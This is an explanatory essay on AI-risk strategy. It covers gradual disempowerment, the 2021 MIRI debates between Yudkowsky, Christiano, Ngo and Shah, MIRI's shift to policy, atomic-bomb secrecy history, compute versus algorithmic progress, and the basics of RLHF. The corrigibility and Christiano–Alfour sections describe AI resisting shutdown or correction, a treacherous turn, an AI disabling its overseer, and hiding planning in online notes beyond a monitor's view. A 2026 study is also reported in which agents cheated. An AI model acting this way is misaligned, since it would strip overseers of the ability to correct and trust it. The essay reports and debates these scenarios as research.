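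Losses in one area can also worsen losses in the others. A company that profits from automation can pay for advertising and lobbying, which may change what people believe and what laws their government passes. Those laws may speed up automation. If AI systems produce most news and entertainment, people may also find it harder to notice these changes or organise against them.

This argument limits Christiano's objection to the Production Web. A company whose AI is aligned with its shareholders will look after them, but that does little for people who own no shares. Christiano noted that taxes usually transfer a lot of wealth from people who save more to people who save less. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this will continue, because governments may need the people who receive the money less. An honest AI adviser could warn those people, but it could not restore the bargaining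 power that their work used to give them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simple economic version, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive. It classifies this as an unintentional risk that arises from many systems together, and much of the remedy it proposes is outside the laboratory, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, regulation and major social reforms, but also for new fundamental research on which to base the reforms. Very little of the alignment research done in 2021 was designed to help with this.

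*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this account and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual scenarios assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption could fail because AI companies need customers and investors, and a society in which most people were losing their incomes might spend less, elect governments that restricted AI, or become too unstable for new data centres. In Critch's story, the automated companies avoid part of this problem by selling to each other, but they must first become able to do without human customers. Whether they could get that far depends on how quickly AI replaces workers and how soon voters and governments respond.

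## The case that the research of 2021 was too weak for the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI agreed with Christiano that alignment was the decisive problem, but did not think anyone was close to solving it. In September 2021 he took questions online from a mostly anonymous group, and one guest asked how he would reassign the researchers present if he were in charge. He answered that he did not know and saw no way out "through hard work alone". In the model of leverage, he put *N*, the chance of catastrophe, close to 1 and *s*, the added chance that a programme solves the problem, close to zero.

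### What a solution would have to achieve

Yudkowsky expected the first developers of AGI to have between three months and two years before many others had it too. He imagined DeepMind succeeding first and holding back, with another company following about a year later. If that company was Anthropic, it might also hold back. But within another couple of years the technology would reach Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies that steal each other's code. Any of them could make the system more powerful by adding computers, and eventually one would add too many.

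If each developer independently has a 90% chance of holding back, two developers will both hold back 81% of the time, but ten will all hold back only 35% of the time. A developer that knew how to build a safe system would therefore still be in danger from the others.

Yudkowsky concluded that the first developer would have to use its AI to stop the other developers, which he called a "pivotal act". His usual example was an AI that designs microscopic self-replicating machines to melt the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He did not propose doing this, and said he had in mind something easier to align. The example showed how much power he thought the job would take, and an AI with that much power could also kill everyone if it had the wrong goals.

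One guest said this sounded like a failure of coordination, since humanity could agree not to build such systems. Yudkowsky thought such an agreement so unlikely that he treated the problem as technical. Critch had also assumed that many developers would compete, but concluded that researchers should work on the competition itself.

### Why safe training might not stay safe

Developers can safely correct an AI system's mistakes only while it is too weak to do great damage. Suppose they train a weak system to stop producing anything people recognise as manipulative. Yudkowsky expected a far more capable version to work out what people notice and find manipulation they miss. He compared this to training a young AI to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain situations. Once it understood arithmetic well enough, it would probably realise that the exception was false.

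He was especially worried about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off even if they built it wrongly. In a November 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah (MIRI's *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*), he predicted that skill at planning would carry over from weak systems to strong ones, but corrigibility would not.

His reason was that planning means finding obstacles and getting around them. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares gave the example of an AI planning to send a laser beam across a room. The AI has to keep fog from scattering the beam, so it also has a reason to stop people from filling the room with fog. Being switched off is an obstacle to almost any plan. MIRI had tried to write a mathematical description of an agent that pursues a goal and still accepts being shut down. Some versions had a reason to talk people into shutting them down,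 and others would bet at absurd odds that nobody would shut them down.

Soares added that almost every training task rewards good planning, while few depend directly on human values, so training teaches planning much more thoroughly than human values.

Yudkowsky also thought that developers could not learn from failure at the most dangerous stage. They could not ask a superintelligent system for a billion designs of tiny machines, build them, mark the lethal ones as bad and retrain the system, because the first lethal machine would kill everyone. Reading the designs before building them would not help much, since no human could work out everything such a machine would do. Nor could people rely on the system's explanation of a design unless they already knew the system was honest.

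Steve Omohundro, another participant in the September discussion, proposed running only software that came with a mathematical proof of safe behaviour. Yudkowsky asked what exactly would be proved. Engineers can prove that a neural network's arithmetic is accurate, but a system with accurate arithmetic can still be trying to harm people. Omohundro suggested starting with limits that are easy to define, such as keeping a robot butler inside the house. He was not yet sure how to constrain an AI's use of language.

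### A field that avoided the hard part

Yudkowsky thought most alignment research had little to do with these difficulties. Researchers liked projects they knew would succeed and lead to a paper, and he thought this ruled out real research from the start. He said he could usually have predicted the results before anyone wrote the paper.

He made a few exceptions. He thought Christiano's fundamental ideas were all wrong, but wanted ten more people like him because hardly anyone else was trying to come up with fundamental ideas. He respected Chris Olah's work on the inner workings of neural networks but expected it to achieve "far too little" and too late. He expected that when developers needed to know whether a system was plotting to kill them, researchers would be able to show them only an interesting pattern in one of its layers.

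He thought more money would not obviously help, because it would pay for more weak research. Christiano was far more hopeful about adding people, and guessed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* that one more person could lower the risk by about 1 in 20,000.

A guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky did not deny that this can work over decades, but he suspected that the guest expected more time and an easier alignment problem than he did.

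### What he thought might still help

Yudkowsky hoped for what he called a miracle, a discovery that would show he was wrong about the problem in a helpful way, and he wanted people to be ready to use it. He thought this would require research teams that could keep secrets. If a company published each step towards AGI, its rivals would need only a few months to build it too, leaving no time to apply a new alignment method. He wanted DeepMind to let small groups work without publishing, and to pay and promote them as well as anyone else.

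He also wanted to try some of his own ideas with about five people he trusted, but no organisation had offered him a suitable arrangement. Even with the means to test 60 ideas for seeing inside neural networks, he expected only about three to work. Those three might give developers better evidence that their AI was planning to kill them, without giving them any way to change that plan.

Yudkowsky thought slowing AI down was just as unpromising. Security officials might persuade other countries that running stolen AGI code was as bad as launching nuclear weapons, but he doubted that this would delay AGI by more than a couple of years. Public alarm might delay it by three months or even two years, but he asked what use that would be if everyone died anyway. One guest replied that public opposition had surely delayed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered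 that nobody had steered that opposition, which had blocked good uses along with bad ones. Fear of AI might just as easily convince politicians that their own country had to build AGI first.

At Critch's prompting, he later added a warning that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. He believed that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather cooperate than destroy the world, and that even one extra year was worth having.

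### Ngo's doubts about the theory

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought AI systems might do much of the alignment work before they became able or inclined to take over. An AI that only learned to prove theorems might become far better at mathematics than any human without having any goals in the outside world. Ngo thought that people seek power partly because evolution rewarded it, but that evolution had done very little to make them good at science. It might therefore be easier to build an AI with Einstein's talent for science than one with an equal talent for taking over the world. He saw GPT-3 as modest evidence for this, since it could reason a little but hardly pursued goals.

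Yudkowsky accepted that if a proof of one very hard theorem would save the world, an AI might find it by combining a huge number of shallow patterns. But an AI that solved alignment would have to understand people and write AI code, which he considered even more dangerous than designing tiny machines. He thought Ngo was underestimating how much these abilities have in common. Training a system to drive red cars well, for example, also gives it the ability to drive blue ones.

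Ngo then questioned the argument's central concept, consequentialism. Yudkowsky called a system "consequentialist" if it searches for actions that will bring about a particular result, and he thought any AI capable of a pivotal act would work this way. Ngo asked for an impressive prediction that someone had made in advance using this theory.

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to find Neptune, but nobody expects to find a planet with probability theory. He thought Ngo should ask whether real AI systems would resemble the abstraction. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. He compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which he considered too loosely defined to make reliable predictions. Even if the concept is precise enough, Yudkowsky's argument depends on a fact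 about future systems that nobody could check in 2021. Yudkowsky had made a successful forecast in 2008, when he said that superintelligent AI would be able to predict how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so long before anyone had built a superintelligence. That supports his view of how capable AI can become, but it isn't evidence about whether its goals will go wrong.

### Shah's middle position

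Shah agreed that powerful planning was frightening and that developers would build systems capable of it. But in the MIRI discussion he gave three reasons for thinking that these systems were not overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe. He did not claim that current methods would make them safe.

First, imperfect methods could raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly. For example, if an AI only proposes plans and people carry them out, a lethal plan has to be complicated enough to fool those people. Second, training might give an AI good enough goals without much special effort. Third, he expected developers to agree to avoid some of the riskiest actions.

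When Yudkowsky demanded concrete examples, Shah described AI assistants that could examine another network by labeling what its parts do, rewriting it as a readable computer program, or searching for situations in which it would behave badly. Yudkowsky said this had always been the plan and he expected it to fail. Shah replied that developers could also train the network on the situations the assistants found, instead of only looking at them.

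The underlying disagreement was about what happens when an AI faces situations very different from its training. Shah saw no strong reason to expect its good behaviour either to survive or to fail. A robot that has practised only in blue cars, for example, can probably drive a red one. Soares said that few tasks teach human values. Shah replied that internet text already contains a great deal about them, and that human feedback trains on them fairly directly.

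Shah also described an AI that starts out unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence, so it has good reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible mistakes. Soares and Yudkowsky pointed out that it does this only until it becomes confident. If its starting assumptions are slightly wrong, it may become confident in the wrong goal and then refuse correction. Shah agreed that it would not let people switch it off, and that its designers should therefore be very careful. His example shows that an AI can be cautious and still plan effectively, but it does not provide the protection against design errors that Yudkowsky wanted.

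### One critical attempt, many earlier experiments

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted much of Yudkowsky's case. He agreed that many alignment projects avoided the key difficulties, and that companies could sell useful AI without solving alignment. He also agreed that developers would have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when a failure could be permanent. But he argued that they could still learn beforehand by deliberately producing small failures, including deception, and finding out which remedies work.

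He also expected AI systems to improve gradually, with no sudden jump from weak to powerful. Developers would keep training them as they improved, so each version would differ only a little from the last. An AI able to design Yudkowsky's tiny machines would have predecessors that did slightly less impressive things, because training rewards impressive work and eliminates systems that hide their abilities. Some of those predecessors could help with alignment research.

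Yudkowsky often compared training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Christiano preferred to compare it to animal breeding, because developers can choose what they select for. He thought that if people had been bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would quite likely be both. He expected this to stop working eventually, but perhaps only at a level far beyond human ability.

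He also thought a difficult project could be done without depending on one brilliant, uncheckable plan. AI systems could learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine them in large projects, working alongside many people at first. Checking work is usually much easier than producing it, so people might be able to judge alignment ideas they could not have thought of themselves.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky relied too much on MIRI's own failures. He argued that society had spent very little effort on alignment, and that MIRI would also have failed at most problems that established sciences routinely solve. He also thought Yudkowsky had a poor record of judging how research works. Yudkowsky had bet that the Higgs boson did not exist, and physicists then found it. He had also expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

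Gradual progress makes Yudkowsky's scenario less likely, but success with earlier versions of an AI cannot fully rule out a treacherous turn by a later one. Christiano admitted that nobody yet knew how hard alignment was.

### Whether money would buy progress

In December 2022 Christiano discussed these questions with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, which also worked on AI safety. Christiano expected alignment to receive between 5% and 50% of all AI investment, depending on how serious the danger looked. Alfour expected 1% to 5%, and thought that after a small accident companies might count spending on their reputation as alignment work.

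Alfour was more worried about what the money would buy. If 30% of AI investment went to alignment but only 2% of that paid for work on the hard part, the useful share would be 0.6% of all AI investment. If alignment received only 3% but half of it was well spent, the useful share would be 1.5%. Christiano noted that the two of them might disagree even about what counted as alignment work, so a forecast of total spending could not settle the matter.

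Alfour thought funders would struggle to recognise good work because ideas such as "intelligence" and "corrigibility" are too abstract to break into measurable parts. Christiano replied that researchers could measure many of the failures that worried him. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that they could study deception in the laboratory if it emerged as a problem.

Alfour answered that methods that worked in the laboratory might fail outside it. For instance, an AI system with internet access could keep notes online, so researchers who looked only inside its neural network would miss part of its thinking. Christiano agreed that a system could use such notes to plan a takeover even if the network alone contained no such plan.

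Christiano also described an experiment that he thought would frighten companies into slowing down. Researchers train a series of AI systems under an overseer who corrects any cheating. The systems behave well until one is capable enough to disable the overseer, and it does so without any failed attempts beforehand. In a typical scenario with serious danger, he expected concern to delay AI by one or two years. Alfour doubted that an experiment would persuade the companies, and thought an AI in real use would wait to act until it expected to win.

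### MIRI turns to policy

After giving up on the research programme it had started in 2017, MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. In 2023 it decided to put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI explained that it had become even less hopeful of finding a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 and its immediate predecessor were more impressive than some of its staff had expected.

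The public and politicians had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened a meeting in the Senate by asking attendees how likely they thought AI was to cause doomsday. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

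One staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI's strength was still research and that it should work on safety standards and on persuading AI companies and government scientists. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that communication and policy were now the top priority, though some technical research continued. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) set out the goal of persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

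Yudkowsky had asked in 2021 what a delay would be for. Under the new strategy, he and Soares wanted humanity to use the time to make people more intelligent, for example by running human minds on computers, and then let those people solve alignment. The strategy also brought MIRI closer to the view of Christiano, who had argued in 2022 that ordinary policy work, though difficult, was much more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of survival implied.

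In May 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which lists about 400 research questions under four possible futures. The team rated the dangers of each future.

| Future | AI escapes control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt AI together, then do so | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races for control of AI | High | Low | High | High |
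| Companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries slow each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's judgements. The team favoured the first future and wanted governments to build an "off switch" in advance: the laws, institutions and technical tools for a halt. Its research questions include how to track AI chips and how to tell whether a country is breaking an agreement. The team admitted that the plan would be hard to carry out and was not a complete strategy. MIRI still saw value in research, but it now saw more leverage in strategy research, which could help governments gain time, than in alignment research that might not be finished soon enough.

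### What evidence up to late 2026 can test

In 2021, Yudkowsky expected public concern to be useless or harmful. By MIRI's own account, he and his colleagues found the response more sensible than they had predicted, which counts against that expectation. This does not show that public concern can stop AI development, and no worldwide halt was in force by late 2026.

He also doubted in 2021 that making models like GPT-3 larger would lead to AGI. He expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to plan by playing games. By late 2026 language models could do far more than GPT-3, including some AI research. But developers had both enlarged the models and changed how they trained them, so this progress does not settle whether size alone would have been enough.

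The strongest evidence against Yudkowsky concerns his argument that an AI able to make a real difference to alignment research would already be dangerous. In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents that were not superintelligent produced better remedies for seven known faults than experienced researchers had proposed. This fits Christiano's forecast that AI would help with research well before it could take over. Yudkowsky could reply that the agents only adjusted the training of small models to correct faults that people could already measure, and that he had always expected such work to be possible but insufficient.

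Some of those agents also cheated. Yudkowsky can take that as a warning of what stronger systems will do, while Christiano can see it as an early failure that researchers can learn from. The researchers could count only the cheating they detected, so the study cannot show whether more capable agents would successfully hide their cheating.

Nobody has yet tested the claim that corrigibility will fail in a system powerful enough to overcome human control. In an earlier exchange on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, Yudkowsky worried that a disagreement like this might not be testable before the critical stage. Christiano would hope to see AI systems behave well while people can still correct them, but Yudkowsky would expect the same behavior from a system that was waiting until it could overcome human control.

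## Whether particular ideas change the path of a technology

People who disagree about the value of safety research often disagree about how technology develops. If demand and money decide which technologies appear, a researcher can publish a result only a little before somebody else would have found it. If a technology's path depends on which ideas people find and when, a small group can have a lasting effect on it, even when many others are pursuing the same technology.

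### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that this is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries have only one name attached because other people dropped the same work when they saw the result in print.

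A list of duplicated discoveries leaves out the ones nobody duplicated, so it cannot show how common duplication is. The time between discoveries also matters, because a second discoverer who arrives three years later may be too late.

The atomic bomb is a useful test because five countries worked on it during the Second World War. The bomb depends on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom and releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, names only two people who thought of a neutron chain reaction before anyone knew that atoms could split: the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard in 1933 and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau in 1934. In January 1939 physicists learned that neutrons split uranium atoms (fission). Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then each thought of the chain reaction within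 about a week of one another.

Fission itself took much longer to find. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, although the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that explanation the same year. If they had understood their experiments then, governments could have started work on a bomb about five years before the war.

The wartime programmes also missed a better way to build the atomic bomb. A uranium bomb needs a rare form of the metal, and the American, British and Soviet teams all tried to separate it with centrifuges and gave up. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with minor changes, using existing engineering, and these centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

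The teams may also have differed in how carefully they checked for danger. In 1942 Edward Teller, of the American project, worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that it could not. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer about whether a fission reaction might continue out of control. One minister's memory is weak evidence, but it illustrates why safeguards may depend on who builds a technology, even if somebody was always going to build it.

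### Acting before a threat appears

People who worked on AI safety in 2021 were preparing for systems that nobody had built. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) describes a search for past cases in which people tackled a severe, complex problem decades in advance, with little help from other scientists and little chance to learn from mistakes. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria.

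| Criterion | What earned a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before they expected the threat | 20 |
| Feedback | They could learn little from trial and error | 10 |
| Complex prediction | The solution depended on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | Solutions to older threats would not work | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was serious and global | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Few other scientists supported the effort | 2 |
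| Specificity | The solution had few other uses | 2 |

The survey found no clear example, though six leads seemed worth studying further. The average score was 5.6. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could produce resistant bacteria scored highest, at 7.11, but the researcher was unsure what effect it had. Every lead scored below Szilard's work on nuclear weapons, which AI Impacts had already studied and scored at 7.24 for comparison.

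A low score means that a case was unlike AI risk, not that the people involved failed. Clair Patterson, who campaigned against leaded petrol, scored only 3.74 because he was responding to a problem that already existed. The survey is therefore no evidence that early action usually fails. It is better evidence that such action is rare, although only half an hour went into each case.

In some cases that had seemed to offer little chance to learn along the way, people turned out to have enough feedback to help them prepare. When Switzerland planned its mountain defences, for instance, it could see which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggested that feedback may be common enough that AI researchers will get it too, as Christiano and Shah expected, or that AI may be an unusual case, as Yudkowsky believed.

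### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic because they disliked secrecy and thought his chain reaction would not work. Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* that the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time would not have worked.

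After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again. In March 1939 his group and Fermi's, both at Columbia University in New York, found that fission releases neutrons. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris found the same thing and published it. The Columbia physicists asked a journal to hold back their papers, while Szilard and his friends won support from physicists in Britain, Denmark and Washington for keeping further results secret.

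The French refused in early April. They thought a bomb was many years away, and they needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. A news report had wrongly credited an American laboratory with their discovery, so the discovery already seemed to be public. They also doubted that everyone would keep an agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them.

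Later that month the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Szilard had delayed the Columbia papers by a few weeks.

Szilard had more success in 1940. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them, and Szilard helped to hold back two especially important results. One was Fermi's finding that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many of them. The other was Louis Turner's description of how a reactor could produce the element now called plutonium, which is much easier to extract than the rare form of uranium.

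| Result held back | What happened elsewhere | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, March 1939 | The French published | A few weeks' delay to the American papers |
| Carbon for reactors, 1940 | German scientists measured carbon wrongly and chose heavy water, which they never had enough of | Possibly a delay to the German reactor until the end of the war |
| Route to plutonium, 1940 | German scientists saw its potential by July 1940; Soviet spies reported it in 1943 | Little effect on Germany; perhaps up to three years' delay in the Soviet Union |

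Even the result about carbon might have made little difference, because keeping a paper secret achieves nothing if rivals would not have read it. Soviet scientists published accurate measurements in a prominent journal, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. American physicists published the first step towards plutonium in June 1940, but the Soviet programme overlooked it for three years.

MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a longer case study by Katja Grace. She concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered because the project fell far behind for other reasons. One was that the Nazis had driven many of the best physicists out of the country.

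The most lasting result of Szilard's campaign was a system of secrecy. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that the scientists' self-censorship grew into review by journals, then civilian government secrecy and finally military secrecy. Most of the people who built this system expected it to end soon after the war, but it became permanent.

Wellerstein thinks Szilard's patent and the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 had little effect on when America built the bomb. The letter led to a small committee that made slow progress. In 1941 British scientists concluded that the United States could build a bomb and sent a report to the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, who did not show it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and helped persuade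 Vannevar Bush, an official with the power to expand the programme.

Ord lists many such people and thinks some of them may have changed the date of the first working bomb by a year or more. The first bombs were ready in July 1945 and Japan surrendered in August, so with a year's delay the war would probably have ended without them. Wellerstein puts more weight on the organisations that produced the bomb than on individuals. Oliphant's visit fits both accounts, because his influence came from persuading people who controlled an organisation.

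### Profitable technologies that people did not pursue

If demand alone determines a technology's path, people will rarely forgo a very valuable technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain from a technology but held back out of concern for others. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, draws lessons from the first three cases.

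Deliberately cooling the planet (geoengineering) might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments that would show whether it is safe. Several countries have restricted nuclear power, and AI Impacts estimates that American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Medical ethics boards have rarely allowed trials that deliberately infect volunteers, though such trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month sooner.

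A few respected scientists had a great deal of influence on geoengineering. The subject was nearly taboo among climate researchers until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

These cases are evidence against the idea that people always develop a technology when there is a financial incentive, but the sums make that evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the benefits would have gone to the public, so it is unclear how much any company or government gave up. The project also looks specifically for cases of restraint, so it cannot show how often restraint fails. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists other possible cases it has not investigated, including human genetic engineering and airships.

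AI would be harder to restrain in these ways. By 2021 it already had a large research community and companies that expected to keep much of the profit. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. And if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, rules that most developers obeyed would not be enough to prevent one.

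### Dividing AI progress between computing power and algorithms

Developers can improve a model by using more computing power or by finding algorithms that make better use of it. To compare the two, researchers estimate how much extra computing power would produce the same improvement as a better algorithm. If a new training method matches an old one's results with a tenth of the computation, it has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 10.

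*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The computing power used for training grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Because these gains multiply, a fair comparison uses their logarithms, which attributes about 38% of the progress to algorithms and 62% to computing power. A later critique suggests that the gain from algorithms may be ten times smaller, which would reduce their share to about 32%.

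Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from test scores instead. They put models and tests on one scale with the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ converts the result into a score between 0% and 100%, with 50% where C equals D. A common scale lets researchers compare old and new models that were never given the same tests.

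Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The study's estimates of how quickly algorithms improved were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find which ideas produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and its successors, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain. Even with estimates from other studies added, the total was below 100-fold.

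Much of the missing gain came from the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older type of network, grew with scale. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2017 gave an advantage of about 77 times. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data also helped more at larger scales.

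Those two ideas account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The transformer alone accounts for about 72%, whereas the 2024 study put its share at only about 20%, equivalent to nearly two years of progress in algorithms. The higher figure relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many. Neither figure shows how much later the transformer would have appeared without its inventors, since somebody else might have found it soon afterwards.

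If an idea's value depends on scale, it is also hard to say how much progress came from computing power and how much from algorithms. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one, and its advantage doubles whenever developers use ten times as much computing power. Developers adopt it and then increase their computing power tenfold every year, without having any more new ideas. Their algorithms seem to become twice as efficient each year when compared with the old method, but don't improve at all when compared with the new one.

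*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, combines computing power and algorithms in a single measure. It notes that this measure cannot distinguish algorithms that mainly reduce the computing power needed for existing abilities from those that make new abilities possible.

### What the split means for research

The more AI progress depends on computing power, the less most research on making AI more capable can change its pace. If algorithms provide 38% of progress, a year without any new ones would set developers back by less than five months, because they would keep buying computing power. One ordinary result is a tiny part of that year's work, so keeping it secret would hardly slow AI down. If a safety researcher published it by accident, the gain in training efficiency would do little harm. An idea as important as the transformer could be an exception. The dispute over ChatGPT's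 effect is largely about the investment that a popular product attracts.

The same share is weak evidence about the leverage of safety research, because the studies behind it measure how well models predict text or answer test questions. A method that stopped a model from deceiving people without changing its scores would not count as progress in these studies. More computing power can bring a dangerous system closer without giving anyone a reliable way to check its goals.

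### A forecast that computing power would stop growing so fast

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined how long developers could keep increasing their computing power. Between 2012 and 2018, the computing power used for the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months. At that rate, by around 2026 a single training run would cost about as much as the annual GDP of the United States. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend could last a few more years at most and that progress would have to depend more on better algorithms.

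They were right that the old pace could not last, but the computing power used for notable models still grew fast. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 4.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling about every six months. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities also kept improving in their data up to late 2025. A researcher who read the forecast in early 2022 and expected a long pause in which to work on safety would not have had one.

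### What evidence would settle the dispute

The best evidence would be how long teams took to reach the same idea without learning it from each other. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress at the usual rate. This suggests that the leading companies could soon have replaced most of each other's capability ideas. But companies also read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so the gap may be small because they copy each other quickly.

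When companies stop publishing their methods, they create something like the separate national programmes of the war. Historians with access to internal records could work out when each company developed a method and whether it already knew about a rival's version. They would need to choose the ideas before knowing which became famous, and include ideas that only one team found. To test the case for safety research, they would also need to check whether teams that independently built the same kind of system had developed the same safeguards.

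If most teams had the safeguard within a few months of building the system, *r* in the model of leverage would be close to 1 for that kind of research. If some teams built the system years before they had the safeguard, earlier work on the safeguard could have mattered.

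## Whether safety research speeds up the danger: the case of human feedback

Safety research can have a capability side effect, meaning that it also makes AI more powerful, useful or profitable. If that effect is large, dangerous systems arrive sooner and the research may do more harm than good. The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People who worried about advanced AI developed it for language models, and the largest AI companies adopted it. Paul Christiano, who did much of the early work, later argued in public with a critic who thought RLHF had made the world more dangerous.

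### How the method works

RLHF starts with a language model that has already learned to continue text. In the first step, the model writes two or more answers to a question, and a paid rater chooses the best one.

In the second step, the developer trains another network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the scores of two answers determine the prediction:

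P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. Answer A is "about eight minutes". Answer B is a list of more questions about eggs, which plausibly continues the text but doesn't help the user. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose A. When a rater chooses A, training widens the gap between the scores a little. When a rater chooses B, training narrows the gap by almost three times as much, because the prediction was further off. Only the gap matters, much as in chess ratings, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

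In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. As in Christiano's Reddit project, developers also penalise the model for straying too far from its starting point, so what they maximise is roughly:

r(answer) − β · log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, p_old is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.46 points.

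Raters work only in the first step. After that, the reward model can score as many answers as the developer wants, which makes the method affordable.

### From a simulated backflip to language models

Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015. An undated early proposal, Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, explains why human feedback is hard to reuse. A developer can use the same database of labelled photographs for every new image-recognition system, but people who score a system's own answers have to score again whenever the system changes and gives different answers. The document proposes training an evaluator to predict the scores, perhaps by having people compare answers. It also notes that the cost of human feedback was already holding back research on controlling AI.

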